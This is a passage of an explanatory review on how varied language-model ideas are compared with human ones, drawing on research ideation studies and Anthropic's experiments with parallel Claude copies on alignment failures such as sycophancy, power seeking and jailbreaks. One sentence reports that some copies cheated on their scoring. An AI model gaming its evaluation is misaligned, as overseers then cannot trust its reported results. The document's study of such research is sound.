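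Repeated samples from one model have the same weakness. Karouzos and colleagues sampled 16 answers to each question from a model and chose the most frequent. Two models each solved about 49% of a set of algebra problems before this voting. Voting raised accuracy by 15 percentage points for the model with more varied correct answers and by 7 for the other. On a test built around popular misconceptions, voting made every model less accurate, because the most frequent answer was often the misconception.

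The most direct test of whether variety or ability matters more for producing answers comes from mixture-of-agents, a method in which several models each write a response and another model combines them into one. *Mixture-of-Agents Enhances Large Language Model Capabilities* (2024) reported that a mixture of open models outperformed GPT-4o on two tests of response quality. *Rethinking Mixture-of-Agents* (2025) replaced the different models with repeated samples from a single strong one, a method called Self-MoA. Self-MoA did better than the mixture on many popular benchmarks, particularly when the mixed models differed in quality.

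So ability mattered more than variety here, the opposite of the result in Hong and Page's model. One likely reason is that their agents never make a solution worse, whereas a weak response can lead the model that combines the responses to a worse answer. The number of attempts probably matters too, since the original mixture used six models, far fewer than a workforce of thousands.

An invented example shows how the number of attempts can reverse the result. A strong model and a weak model can each solve 80% of a set of problems, and whether one can solve a problem is independent of whether the other can. On the problems it can solve, the strong model has a 50% chance of success at each attempt, and the weak model has a 10% chance. The table gives the share of problems that at least one attempt solves.

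| Attempts per problem | All by the strong model | Half by each |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | 78.8% | 76.5% |
| 60 | 80.0% | 95.3% |

With six attempts, those given to the weak model are mostly wasted. By sixty, the strong model has already solved everything it can, and the weak model solves most of the problems that remain. Real models probably fail on many of the same problems, which would shrink the benefit. Self-MoA is therefore good evidence against diluting a small team with weaker models, but not much evidence about adding a few to a very large team.

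### Prompting for variety

Changing the prompt is cheaper than changing the model. Wenger and Kenett repeated the test of unusual uses with different general instructions:

| Instruction to the models | Distance between models' answers | Originality of individual answers |
|---|---|---|
| Be a helpful assistant | 0.459 | 0.711 |
| Be creative | 0.503 | 0.733 |
| Be as original as possible, for a $200 prize | 0.576 | 0.754 |
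| Be bland and unoriginal | 0.492 | 0.702 |

The strongest instruction closed about 42% of the gap in variety between models and people, whose answers were 0.738 apart. Individual originality also rose. But asking for bland answers also increased the distance between models, so creativity can't account for all of the added variety.

Schaeffer and colleagues tried five rewordings of the request for a metaphor on 12 topics. One gave the model the persona of a poet known for startling imagery. Another asked the model first to consider what most language models would write, then to choose something else. With the persona, the pooled answers spread over nearly three times as many dimensions of the embedding space. The most common idea's share of classifiable answers fell from 48% to about 35% under the strongest rewordings, but the effective number of ideas rose only from 3.3 to 4.0, a change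 that chance could explain. The share of answers that fitted no clear idea also roughly doubled. Schaeffer and colleagues did not test whether quality suffered.

This suggests that a persona may change how a model writes more than the ideas it produces. Murthy and colleagues found that personas with an age, occupation and home town added less variety than unrelated Wikipedia sentences did, even when the words in those sentences were scrambled. Raising the temperature, which makes unlikely words more probable, added even less variety and often made the output incoherent. *IDEAFix* (2026) tested prompts meant to steer models away from obvious solutions. It found that these prompts can make individual ideas more novel, but that different models still produced similar ideas and heavily favoured digital technology.

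Another approach is to ask for many answers at once. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) describes verbalized sampling as a way around typicality bias. The user asks for several answers, such as five jokes about coffee, with a probability for each, then picks one at random according to those probabilities. *No Single Best Model for Diversity* (2026) found that this did about as well as, or worse than, just asking for all the answers. On a set of simple questions with many correct answers, GPT-4o's first answer covered 6% of them, its first ten 48% and its first hundred 93%. With one wording of verbalized sampling, a hundred answers covered 87%.

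Those figures show that a model can know many answers that it rarely gives first. Asking for a list probably helps because the model can see its earlier answers and avoid repeating them. A hundred copies that can't read one another's work may all start with the same answer, unless an operator gives each a different starting point.

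## Research ideas from language models and from human scientists

A model that repeats itself when writing metaphors for time might still be inventive in research, since finding such a metaphor takes no expertise. The first large study of research ideas, *Can LLMs Generate Novel Research Ideas?* (2024), by Si, Yang and Hashimoto, involved over 100 researchers in natural language processing, the branch of computer science that deals with human language. Some wrote ideas for new projects. Others rated those ideas and a language model's without knowing which were which, and they judged the model's ideas more novel but slightly less feasible.

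The model's ideas were very repetitive. Si and colleagues had it generate 4,000 ideas on each topic, and only about 200 remained after software removed near-duplicates. They didn't ask people for 4,000 ideas on a topic, so there is no human figure for comparison.

The model's advantage disappeared when people carried out the ideas. In *The Ideation-Execution Gap* (2025), the same three authors randomly assigned each of 43 researchers an idea from either an expert or the model, and each researcher spent over 100 hours working on it. Reviewers then scored the finished work. The model's ideas fell further below their original scores than the experts' ideas did on every measure, including novelty. So an expert's first impression of an idea's novelty is not a very good guide to the results it will produce.

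Both studies used ideas from a 2024 model and are now mainly of historical interest. Research from 2026 compares newer models with people and focuses more on the whole range of ideas.

### The kinds of research that models propose

Chen, Zhao and Cohan (2026), in *Measuring the Gap Between Human and LLM Research Ideas*, started from 11,683 published papers, about half from machine-learning conferences and half from the journal *Nature Communications*. For each paper, a language model extracted the main idea and picked out the earlier works that had probably led to it, about six on average. Nine models then read the titles and abstracts of those works and proposed one new idea each. GPT-5.4-mini, which was also one of the nine, sorted all the ideas, human and artificial, by why the research was needed and how it would proceed:

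- The possible reasons were a contradiction, a missing explanation, assumptions that are too narrow, a lack of evidence, separate lines of work that need connecting, a risk of failure, and a shortage of resources.
- The possible methods were combining separate lines of work, extending earlier work to new conditions, making something more reliable, deriving a theory, measuring something systematically, building a tool or material, and optimizing.

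Chen and colleagues measured variety by normalized entropy, which is Shannon entropy divided by its maximum (here log₂ 7), so an even spread over all seven categories scores 1. An even spread over 7^H categories would score H, and the table gives 7^H in brackets.

| Source of ideas | Reasons | Methods |
|---|---|---|
| Human papers | 0.926 (6.1) | 0.920 (6.0) |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.758 (4.4) | 0.874 (5.5) |
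| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.737 (4.2) | 0.879 (5.5) |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 0.683 (3.8) | 0.845 (5.2) |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.658 (3.6) | 0.734 (4.2) |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 0.642 (3.5) | 0.828 (5.0) |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.640 (3.5) | 0.745 (4.3) |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 0.598 (3.2) | 0.723 (4.1) |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 0.568 (3.0) | 0.814 (4.9) |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 0.550 (2.9) | 0.735 (4.2) |

All nine models were less varied than the human papers on both measures, and they favored the same kinds of ideas. Between 47% and 64% of each model's ideas were justified by the need to connect separate lines of work, compared with 12% of human ideas. The method was to combine such lines in 23% to 39% of the models' ideas and 5% of the human ones. Larger models weren't much more varied. DeepSeek, Qwen and GPT-OSS were each tested in two sizes, and each time the larger model gave less varied reasons.

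The gap was wider in machine learning, the field closer to alignment research. There, 59 to 82% of the models' ideas aimed to connect separate lines of work, compared with 14% of human ideas. For the *Nature Communications* papers, the figures were 24 to 54% for the models and 10% for humans.

These differences are in how often each kind of idea appeared, and the models still produced the rarer kinds. Chen and colleagues looked more closely at Qwen3-8B and DeepSeek-V4-Flash and found that about 9.1% of human ideas consisted of replacing part of an existing approach, compared with 0.92% of the two models' ideas. At those rates, and with one idea each, it would take 24 people or about 250 copies of a model to have a 90% chance of producing at least one such idea. That is a disadvantage for the models, but 250 copies may well cost less than 24 people.

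The calculation assumes that the 0.92% applies to every problem. That figure might instead come from a few problems where replacing something is the obvious move, in which case extra copies would never propose it on the others. The study can't distinguish these cases, because it has only one idea from each model and one human idea per set of papers. The results therefore show what a model tends to propose across thousands of different problems, whereas a laboratory would want to know how much the ideas of a thousand copies and of a thousand people vary on the same problem. Anthropic's experiment with parallel copies, for which 28 alignment researchers supplied ideas, comes closer to that.

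### Whether people and models had the same information

The human scientists knew far more than six abstracts could tell them, and they could draw on failed experiments, advice from colleagues and often years of work on the subject. Chen and colleagues tested whether more reading would help by giving two models their own summaries of the full papers. The share of ideas about connecting lines of work rose from 46% to 55% for Qwen3-8B and from 49% to 52% for DeepSeek-V4-Flash, so a lack of detail about the earlier papers doesn't explain the gap. A lack of practical experience still might, and copies that run their own experiments would gain some.

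The task also encouraged the models to combine existing work. Each model received a handful of papers and a prompt that described it as a scientist "skilled at synthesizing ideas from existing literature". More neutral wording changed the share of connecting ideas only slightly, from 50% to 45% for Qwen3-8B and from 52% to 55% for DeepSeek-V4-Flash. But the neutral prompt still presented several papers and asked for one idea based on them, so it still encouraged combination to some extent.

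Another problem is that the study compared published human ideas with the models' first attempts. The scientists had probably dropped or changed many of their first ideas before publishing, and reviewers may have rejected other papers for merely combining two known methods. If scientists' unpublished first ideas are also full of such combinations, the study exaggerates the difference between people and models.

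Using a model to assign the categories could also bias the count, for example if GPT-5.4-mini reacted to words such as "integrate" that models often use. Two of the researchers checked its labels on 150 papers, and their average agreement with it was high, at 0.84 for reasons and 0.81 for methods on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance. This is weaker evidence than blind labelling would have been, because they could see the model's label when they made their own judgement, which tends to raise agreement, and they had already used the same 150 papers to refine the categories. Even so, labelling errors would have to be large, and much more common for one kind of author, to turn equal shares into 12% and 47%.

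Embedding similarity, which doesn't depend on the categories, also shows the models' ideas to be closer to each other than to the human idea. For ideas from the same papers, the average similarity between Qwen3-8B's and DeepSeek-V4-Flash's ideas was 0.83, while the human idea's similarity was 0.72 to Qwen3-8B's and 0.78 to DeepSeek-V4-Flash's. Part of this gap may reflect how models write, as with the metaphors for time.

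### Null hypotheses and the effect of reasoning

A larger study asked scientists to judge ideas about their own research. Bao, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Thousands of scientists find AI rarely says no in science*, collected 121,640 preprints (papers posted before peer review) in biology, medicine, chemistry and social science. From each preprint they extracted the puzzle its authors wanted to solve, the background and the authors' own hypotheses. They discarded a puzzle and its background if any sentence in either came too close to the authors' hypotheses. They gave the rest to 26 models and asked each for as many hypotheses as the authors had stated. They then emailed each preprint's authors five of the models' hypotheses. 6,749 scientists took part and supplied 25,139 usable sets of ratings.

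The study compared 19 non-reasoning models with seven reasoning models, which write out a line of thought before they answer. The non-reasoning models' hypotheses clustered together. The reasoning models' hypotheses were more spread out, and their variety did not differ significantly from that of the human authors' hypotheses.

This seems to contradict Chen and colleagues, who switched reasoning on in two models and found that their ideas became less varied. Qwen3-8B's share of ideas about connecting lines of work rose from 50% to 71%, and DeepSeek-V4-Flash's rose from 52% to 59%. Chen and colleagues' test isolates the effect of reasoning better, because it compares each model with itself, but it covers only two models.

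The two studies also measured different things. Bao and colleagues used embeddings, which reflect a hypothesis's subject, while Chen and colleagues counted types of argument. A model that reasons for longer could connect more distant subjects but still rely on making connections every time, so both results could be right. Chen and colleagues' result would be more worrying for a workforce of copies, because it is easy to assign copies different subjects but may not be easy to make them approach problems differently.

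Bao and colleagues' other main finding is that all 26 models proposed null hypotheses, which predict that an expected effect is absent, far less often than humans did. Humans proposed at least one in only 0.8% of papers. When a paper included a null hypothesis, no model proposed one in 90.6% of cases. Giving the models web search or more background from the paper didn't close the gap.

A null hypothesis can save a field a lot of work. If an alignment technique has no effect outside its inventors' laboratory tests, nobody will check until someone suspects it. Bao and colleagues think language models tend not to propose null hypotheses partly because of their training data, since scientists seldom publish null results. They add that failed experiments and rejected proposals mostly go unrecorded, so a model can't learn from them. The human authors may have had preliminary results that made a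 null hypothesis plausible.

An operator could tell some copies to propose null hypotheses. Bao and colleagues doubt that prompting would be enough, but their evidence comes from models acting as judges, whose scores barely spread out even when the prompt encouraged extreme ones. Any model can write that A has no effect on B, but it is harder to choose an A and B for which that would be surprising and worth testing. The study didn't examine whether models can do this on request.

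### Who picks the ideas

Bao and colleagues used cosine similarity to measure how closely each AI hypothesis resembled the rating scientist's own. A hypothesis with a similarity 0.1 higher scored about 0.3 points lower for novelty and 0.3 points higher for its chance of being true, on a nine-point scale. Scientists were also more willing to pursue hypotheses closer to their own, even after allowing for those ratings.

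So raters give higher scores to ideas like their own, but not for novelty. This may help explain the 2024 result, because an idea unlike anything a reviewer has worked on looks novel whether or not it is good. Human supervisors could therefore also reduce the variety of a workforce's research. If a thousand copies proposed widely different projects and the supervisors approved those that felt familiar and likely to succeed, the approved projects would be much more alike than the proposals. Bao and colleagues suggest that such filtering could explain how science can narrow even though reasoning models' ideas are as varied as people's.

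Replacing the human judges with models brings other problems. The models' ratings correlated only weakly with the scientists' (at most 0.35) and clustered in the upper middle of the scale. The models also rated AI hypotheses higher than human ones. For novelty, DeepSeek-R1 gave AI hypotheses an average of 7.3 and the authors' own 6.2, while Gemini 2.5 Flash gave averages of 6.7 and 4.4. A smaller model that Bao and colleagues trained on the scientists' ratings did better, choosing the hypothesis that the scientist preferred in about 60 to 70% of pairs. Such a model is useful for sorting thousands of ideas, but it would reproduce the scientists' preference for familiar ones.

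These scientists, unlike the reviewers in 2024, knew that a model had written the hypotheses. Senior researchers were less willing to pursue the hypotheses regardless of how they rated them, perhaps because they came from a model.

### More ideas and different starting points

Product design allows a fairer comparison in one respect, because people and models can start from the same instructions. Terwiesch, Meincke and colleagues (2026), in *AI and Its Impact on Creativity and Diversity*, compared ideas from 50 business students with ideas from GPT-4 for products that college students might buy for $50 or less. They also reanalysed three earlier studies, which gave them five datasets of product and creative ideas. In the pooled data, the average similarity between ideas was 0.090 higher for AI than for people (95% confidence interval 0.038 to 0.142). AI ideas were more similar in all five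 datasets, but the gap ranged from 0.018 for unusual uses of objects to almost 0.39 in one comparison of business problems.

Writing style explains only a little of this. When Terwiesch and colleagues had a model rewrite all the product ideas from students and GPT-4, 80 to 90% of the difference between the two sets remained.

GPT-4's product ideas nevertheless scored better on purchase intent. College-age raters said how likely they were to buy each of 400 product ideas, half from students and half from GPT-4. Of the 40 highest-rated ideas, 35 came from GPT-4. The student ideas least like GPT-4's also tended to be less popular, so in this case GPT-4's ideas left out little that customers wanted. Research may be different, because an unpopular idea can turn out to be right.

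The pooled datasets contain only GPT-3 and GPT-4, which are several generations old. Terwiesch and colleagues also tried later models on the student task, and most produced more varied ideas. People scored 0.773 for variety, the original GPT-4 scored 0.585, and GPT-4 Turbo scored 0.756. A pool drawn equally from four developers' models scored 0.763, which was not significantly below people but hardly better than GPT-4 Turbo alone. However, OpenAI's later reasoning model o3-mini scored only 0.495, after suggesting a great many desk organizers.

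Azad and Baten (2026), in *Ex Ante Evaluation of AI-Induced Idea Diversity Collapse*, found that three more recent models (GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash) all still produced less varied stories, advertising slogans and unusual uses for objects than people did. Giving the models a mixture of personalities narrowed the gap. But none of the comparisons of variety described here includes the strongest models of late 2026, so they may overstate the problem for a workforce built now.

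Two of Terwiesch and colleagues' results apply directly to copies. Ideas varied much less when each came from a separate session of GPT-4o, the arrangement closest to copies that don't communicate, than when each session produced many ideas. However, increasing the number of AI ideas from 100 to 1,000 kept extending their coverage of the range of possible products until it nearly matched people's, though some areas that people had explored remained hard for the models to reach.

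Different personas or design constraints also helped. In research, the natural equivalent is to give each copy a different scientist's background. In a small pilot reported in *Diversifying Personalized Research Ideation against AI-Induced Homogenization*, Xu, Wang and colleagues (2026) gave Claude Haiku the biographies and publication titles of 24 AI researchers and had it suggest one research direction for each. The 24 suggestions formed 22 distinct groups. Two groups each contained a pair of nearly identical suggestions, and all four of these concerned uncertainty in medical image analysis.

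This result is compatible with finding only 200 distinct ideas out of 4,000, because small samples contain few repeats even when the pool is small. If a model had a pool of only 200 equally likely ideas, 24 draws would yield 22.7 distinct ones on average, while 4,000 draws would yield all 200. The pilot also covered three different fields and had no comparison group without personal profiles, so it can't show how much the profiles helped.

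Xu and colleagues' main experiment, with 95 researchers, is more informative. They measured how similar each suggestion was to the closest other suggestion in the set. This similarity averaged 0.704 with brief profiles and one suggestion each, and 0.663 with detailed profiles and a choice of the best-fitting suggestion for each researcher. When the software also avoided suggestions that resembled those already chosen for others, the average fell to 0.608, with almost no loss in how well the suggestions suited the researchers. Different contexts helped, and coordinating the choices across researchers helped at least as much.

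### Choosing experiments well

A person or model with a narrow range of ideas may still have good judgement about which experiments to run. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) tests this judgement with eight open-ended AI research tasks, such as selecting training data or making a model resist hostile prompts. The person or model being tested designs the experiments and interprets the results, while the same coding agent, running on Claude Opus 4.8, carries out everyone's experiments. Each attempt gets 40 hours of computing time on one H100 GPU.

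At least two of 24 human experts attempted each task, and Jaffe and Sherburn used the best attempt as the standard. They then compared how much computing time a model and the expert needed to reach the same score. A model that needs 20 hours to match what the expert achieved in 40 has a multiplier of 2.

Claude Opus 5.5 had an average multiplier of 2.3 (95% confidence interval 1.15 to 4.37). Its attempts cost $282 each on average, compared with $9,123 for an expert's. It was more efficient on average than the best expert on each task, though not necessarily on every task. The leading models' multiplier has doubled about every three months since December 2025. Their final scores, regardless of computing time, have doubled more slowly, every 14.6 months.

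The tasks favour models in some ways. They have clear scores and quick feedback, and nobody has to decide which problem is worth working on. On four tasks, Jaffe and Sherburn hid the scoring method from the model, which makes the work more like a fuzzy task, and Claude Opus 5.0's multiplier fell from 1.12 to 0.54. With so few tasks, the fall could be due to chance, and the comparison put the model at a disadvantage because the experts had seen the scores. Models were also worse than experts at telling a real improvement from noise. The best experts began by measuring how much results varied between identical runs, which Claude Fable 5.1 rarely did.

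To see whether success came from new ideas, Jaffe and Sherburn had a model classify 540 of the final submissions from 18 models. Some tuned a known recipe, some combined published methods, and some changed a published method's structure. None contained a major component that was new to the literature, and neither did about 1,600 other experiments from the most successful runs. The experts' submissions had no such component either. Of those, 20% tuned a known recipe, 72% combined published methods and 8% changed a method's structure. Forty hours on one GPU may be too little for anyone to invent a method, or these tasks may not need a new one. Before GPT-5.6 Sol, at most one in 30 of any model's submissions changed a method's structure, so stronger models do seem to be moving beyond combining published methods.

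TasteVal measures ability but not breadth, because Jaffe and Sherburn scored each attempt separately and didn't report whether repeated attempts by one model tried the same things. A rough calculation shows how better judgement can offset a lack of breadth. In the earlier example of a laboratory with GPU time for only 100 experiments, people succeeded 63% of the time and copies 44%, because the copies might lack the needed approach. If better judgement made the copies' 100 experiments as useful as 230, their chance of success would also be 63%, but no improvement in judgement could raise it above 70%.

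## Anthropic's parallel copies of Claude working on alignment problems

Two 2026 experiments from Anthropic resemble the plan of running many copies much more closely than the studies of single research ideas do. In each, copies of one Claude model spent days on an alignment problem, proposing methods, running experiments and reading one another's results. The researchers recorded which kinds of method the copies tried and tested whether different starting points would make them search more widely. Different starting points seemed to help a great deal in the April experiment but made no clear difference in the August one.

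### A weak teacher and a strong student

In the first experiment, described in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues set nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 to work on weak-to-strong supervision. People may one day have to supervise AI systems more capable than themselves. Researchers study this with existing models by having a weak model, which stands in for the people, teach a strong one. The teacher was Qwen1.5-0.5B-Chat, a small open model, and the student was Qwen3-4B-Base, about eight times as large. In the main task, the student had to choose the better of two chatbot replies. It could learn from the teacher's choices, some of which were wrong, but not from the correct answers.

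The score was the performance gap recovered (PGR), which EleutherAI, a research group that has studied the same problem, writes as

(student − weak) / (ceiling − weak).

"Weak" is the teacher's performance, "student" is the student's performance after learning from the teacher, and "ceiling" is the student's performance after learning from the correct answers instead. If the teacher is right 60% of the time, the student is right 75% of the time, and the ceiling is 80%, the PGR is 0.75. A student that copied all the teacher's answers, including its mistakes, would score 0.

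Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning four methods from earlier research, and their best PGR was 0.23. The copies reached 0.97 in five days. They used 800 hours of agent time in total and cost about $18,000, or $22 per agent-hour, including the computing for their experiments.

The comparison favours the copies in several ways. The two authors tuned existing methods, whereas the copies could invent new ones. If each author worked eight hours a day, the two of them spent 112 hours in total, about a seventh of the copies' time. The copies could also submit answers for scoring as often as they liked, so Wen and colleagues accept that the test set in effect helped to select the methods. The result is strong evidence that copies can do this kind of research, but not of how nine copies compare with nine people.

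### Copies with and without a direction

Wen and colleagues ran two teams of nine Claude copies. Each copy in the directed team began with a different, deliberately vague suggestion. According to Anthropic's summary of the study, for example, one copy was to use interpretability tools, which examine a model's internal workings, and another was to think about reweighting the training data. The undirected team received no suggestions. Both teams could share findings through a forum.

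Claude then sorted every idea into one of eleven method families: self-training, ensembles, distillation, data filtering, confidence weighting, changes to the loss function, unsupervised elicitation, curricula, model internals, evolutionary methods and "other". At each step, Wen and colleagues calculated the Shannon entropy of the families that the active copies were working in.

The undirected copies soon converged on a few families of methods, mainly self-training, in which a model learns from its own predictions. Wen and colleagues call this "entropy collapse". The directed copies kept working on a wider range of methods, improved faster and reached a final PGR of 0.97. The undirected copies reached almost three times the human score, which implies a PGR a little below 0.69.

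The spread of the directed team seems to have been productive, because several very different methods worked. Wen and colleagues describe five:

| Method | What it does with the teacher's choices | PGR |
|---|---|---|
| Consistency search with evolution strategy | Looks inside the student for a signal of which reply is better, gives most weight to choices that agree with it, then improves the student by trial and error | 0.93 |
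| EM posterior | Estimates when the teacher is likely to be wrong and corrects its choices | 0.78 |
| Overlap density | Keeps the half of the choices that best fit the way the student itself groups the examples | 0.75 |
| MDL curriculum | Starts with the choices the teacher was surest of, then adds the rest | 0.68 |
| Epiplexity | Measures how much the student learns from each example and gives less weight to those that teach it little | 0.62 |

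The first three scored higher than anything the undirected team found. Wen and colleagues had expected many of the successful directions to fail. Copies with the same weights could therefore work productively in other families once they were directed there, so the undirected team's narrowness doesn't mean that the model knew only self-training.

The main weakness of this comparison is that there was only one team of each kind. If the suggestions had no effect, the directed team would still have come first half the time. Wen and colleagues didn't run pairs of teams under identical conditions, so we don't know how much such teams differ by chance, although a gap of nearly 0.3 looks too large to be luck. Their error bands for entropy come from resampling the copies within a team, and copies that read the same forum aren't independent.

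### Ideas generated in advance

During development, Wen and colleagues also tried having the model write a long list of specific ideas and then distributing them among the copies. The copies made much less progress than they did with vague suggestions. The list was heavily skewed towards a few directions, again including self-training. More rounds of sampling, checking and debate among copies reduced the skew but didn't remove it. Many of the ideas also sounded sensible but didn't work. Copies that had committed to these ideas kept wasting computing time after the first bad results, when they would otherwise have changed direction.

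Wen and colleagues also considered evolutionary search, in which a program selects and alters ideas according to their scores. The program can keep the search varied by favouring neglected directions, but it uses only the scores. If an idea fails because of one badly chosen setting, the program may abandon the whole direction, while an agent can read the training logs, correct the setting and try again. A rule that guarantees variety may therefore discard information that a good researcher would use. These observations come from development runs, and the researchers didn't confirm them at full scale.

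Wen and colleagues also address the objection that AI models lack research taste. They write that if taste means only choosing directions that turn out well, it is debatable "whether we need taste or just diversity". They give the example of estimating the probability that each of the teacher's choices is correct, which sounds elegant but may do worse than simple self-distillation. Anthropic's summary adds that copies might make up for a lack of taste by trying many ideas.

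This is plausible when tests are quick. Suppose one idea in fifty works and each test takes two hours. Finding a good idea takes about 100 agent-hours, or $2,200 at the April rate. If each test takes two weeks of continuous work, the same search takes nearly two years and costs about $370,000, so good judgement about what to try is worth much more.

The experiment also gives a reason to doubt that running many experiments is enough. The undirected copies could do that too, and they still fell behind. If that difference was real, it came from variety, which people supplied through a small contribution of a few suggested words per copy.

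### Methods that worked only where the copies found them

Wen and colleagues tested two of the copies' methods on other tasks. The best one scored 0.94 on judging answers to mathematics problems and 0.47 on judging computer code. The second scored 0.75 on mathematics but made results worse on code, because it relied on the student's untrained guesses, which were much less accurate on code.

Wen and colleagues also tried the EM posterior method on Claude Sonnet 4, using the systems that Anthropic uses to train its products. The score rose by 0.5 points, which could be chance. The method works only if the model has fairly clear preferences of its own before training, and on this data the preferences were too weak to correct many labels. The researchers suspect that they measured those preferences badly, since they tried only one simple way. Because they tested only one method with one way of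 measuring, the result is little evidence about the other methods.

Having several different methods may be useful even after a search has succeeded. The copies tended to exploit features of the particular models and data they were given, so any one method may fail elsewhere. If each of five methods had an independent 30% chance of working on a production model, the chance that at least one did would be 83%. For five variants of the same method, the chance would be much closer to 30%, because they would probably fail for the same reason.

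### Five copies on each of ten failures

The second experiment was much larger. In August 2026, Chen, Wen and Kirchner reported in *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* that copies of Claude Opus 4.8 had tried to correct ten kinds of misbehaviour in small open models. The misbehaviours included sycophancy (agreeing with a user who is wrong), power seeking and compliance with jailbreaks (prompts designed to get round a model's safety training).

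Five copies worked on each failure. Four other agents, running on Claude Sonnet 4.6, first surveyed the published methods. Each copy then worked in cycles for up to 48 hours. In each cycle, it read the survey and the other copies' results, chose a method, described it in a short paper before seeing any results from it, trained the target model for about half an hour, and posted its score to a shared forum. Each cycle began in a fresh session, with a file of notes on what the copy had learned so far.

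Three to five benchmarks measured each failure. A method's score on each benchmark was the share it closed of the gap between the untrained model and a perfect result. The overall score was the geometric mean of these shares, which rewards methods that help on every benchmark. A method that closed 80%, 80% and 10% of the gap on three benchmarks would score 40%, and one that closed none of the gap on any one benchmark would score zero. Methods that clearly damaged the model's general abilities were ineligible.

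The copies proposed 1,601 methods, which Chen and colleagues sorted by the main way each one trained the model. The categories included supervised fine-tuning, which uses examples of good answers; preference optimization, which uses pairs of better and worse answers; and self-distillation, which trains a model to match answers it gives under more favourable conditions.

| Failure | Methods | Most common kind of training | Share of methods | Gap closed by the best method |
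|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reward hacking | 44 | Preference optimization | 100% | 96% |
| Sycophancy | 216 | Self-distillation | 98% | 26% |
| Privacy violation | 209 | Supervised fine-tuning | 96% | 57% |
| Power seeking | 125 | Preference optimization | 95% | 41% |
| Prompt injection | 149 | Supervised fine-tuning | 94% | 79% |
| Deception | 162 | Supervised fine-tuning | 90% | 82% |
| Hallucination | 200 | Supervised fine-tuning | 88% | 40% |
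| Social bias | 169 | Preference optimization | 61% | 60% |
| Jailbreaks | 150 | Supervised fine-tuning | 59% | 67% |
| Concealing uncertainty | 177 | Supervised fine-tuning | 51% | 39% |

The best methods also improved results on larger models and on benchmarks the copies had never seen. In a separate test, Claude Sonnet 5 tried over 50 ways of training an early version of Claude Opus 4.8. The best closed 65% of the safety gap, compared with 72% for the released model, so in this case automated research produced something useful at production scale. In both experiments, some copies cheated, and the researchers excluded the cheating they found.

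### How narrow the search was

The 98% share is based on very broad categories, which can hide variety among the methods. Chen and colleagues also sorted the methods into seven to ten finer families for each failure, taken from the research literature. By this measure, the search for ways to reduce reward hacking stayed varied to the end, although all 44 methods used preference optimization. The searches on privacy violation and hallucination also stayed varied. Most of the others settled on a single approach partway through. Averaged over all ten searches, the entropy was about half its maximum and declined slightly.

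Shared weights are only one possible cause of the convergence. All five copies read the same survey, and Chen and colleagues attribute the convergence to the dominant literature on each failure. For sycophancy, the copies followed a well-known paper from 2023. The rules also limited each method to half an hour on one GPU, which is rarely enough for reinforcement learning, and only two of the 1,601 methods relied mainly on it. Five people with the same survey, scoreboard and time limit might have converged too.

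The copies also changed methods during their work on jailbreaks and on concealing uncertainty, starting with supervised fine-tuning and switching to preference optimization about halfway through, once it was doing better. Because they switched in response to results, their move to preference optimization doesn't show that they were unable to think of anything else.

Chen and colleagues also repeated the work on sycophancy with a team that couldn't leave the wrong family of methods. It could use only supervised fine-tuning, with any training data it could build. This team proposed more methods than any other team compared, but its best method closed only 4.5% of the gap, while the unrestricted team's best closed 26.4%. When the restricted team could also use self-distillation, its best result rose to 18.7%. As in the formula for coverage, extra attempts couldn't make up for a missing approach.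 Each figure comes from a single run, but the differences are large.

So the unrestricted copies were right to prefer self-distillation to supervised fine-tuning. It is less clear that they should have spent 98% of their attempts on self-distillation, since sycophancy was also the failure they made the least progress on.

### Breadth and progress

Chen and colleagues conclude that how broadly the copies explored did not correlate with their progress. Over the ten searches, variety stayed roughly flat while the best score kept rising.

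This is weak evidence that breadth doesn't matter. The best score so far can never fall, and variety barely changed, so the two could hardly have moved together. Watching one team over time also can't show whether it would have done better with more variety. Chen and colleagues also report that a typical search reached about 80% of its final score in the first quarter of its run, which they describe as the productive, exploratory phase. But most searches find the easy improvements first, whatever their breadth, so the early gains may not have come from exploring.

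Extra attempts eventually stopped helping. In each of two longer tests, 12 copies spent a week trying to correct ten failures at once in a larger model. On the larger of the two models, the best eligible method appeared 80 hours before the end, and the next 112 submissions failed to beat it. The copies may have run out of ideas, or they may have reached the limit of what the model could learn. Some methods scored higher, but all of them made the model refuse more harmless requests.

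Varying the tests helped much more clearly than varying the copies. Three teams, each with eight copies, tried to improve one model's resistance to jailbreaks, and each team saw scores from only one benchmark. All three did well on their own benchmark. But when Chen and colleagues tried the winning methods on three measures that each team had not seen, the average change was at most 0.03 on a scale from 0 to 1.

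### Thirty ideas from people

For a human comparison, Chen and colleagues collected 30 ideas from 28 researchers, who had worked on AI safety for 2.5 years on average and had each published on at least one of the failures. The researchers had up to eight hours per idea, and their ideas covered seven of the ten failures. The copies searched for an average of 6.4 hours, and their best method beat the best human idea on all seven.

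The people worked under a severe handicap because they couldn't test their ideas and improve them. On three of the seven failures, no human idea both preserved the model's general abilities and scored above zero. A researcher who had seen that result could often have tried a gentler version. The copies could submit about 150 methods and keep the best, which also inflates their score. If random error in the scoring had a standard deviation of three points, the luckiest of 150 equally good methods would appear about eight points better than it was. Chen and colleagues see the comparison as support for a division of labour, rather than as a direct contest between people and copies. In that division, people choose the benchmarks, copies find promising methods and people refine them.

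The comparison also depends on which results are averaged. In Anthropic's summary, automated research closed 85% of the gap on deception, and human researchers closed 20%. The first figure averages the best method from each of several runs, while the second averages all six human ideas. The copies' best method was only about 20% better than the best human idea.

The difference in cost is clearer. A copy cost about $4 an hour to run, while Chen and colleagues paid their human researchers $150 an hour. At these rates, five copies working for 48 hours cost $960, less than the $1,200 for eight hours of one person's time. The 30 human ideas would have cost up to $36,000, enough for 37 such runs. The $4 covers only the use of the model, whereas the $22 in April also covered the experiments, so the two figures don't show that copies became five times cheaper.

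Each run of 150 methods, at half an hour per method, takes 75 GPU-hours, so those 37 runs would also need nearly 2,800 GPU-hours. If GPU time is scarce, the people look better. On jailbreaks, the copies needed 14.5 hours to beat the best of seven human ideas. They would have tried about 45 methods by then if they worked at a steady pace over a full 48-hour run, and more if the run was shorter. This rough estimate from one case suggests that an expert's idea may be worth several of a copy's when each idea gets one test.

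### How varied the human ideas were

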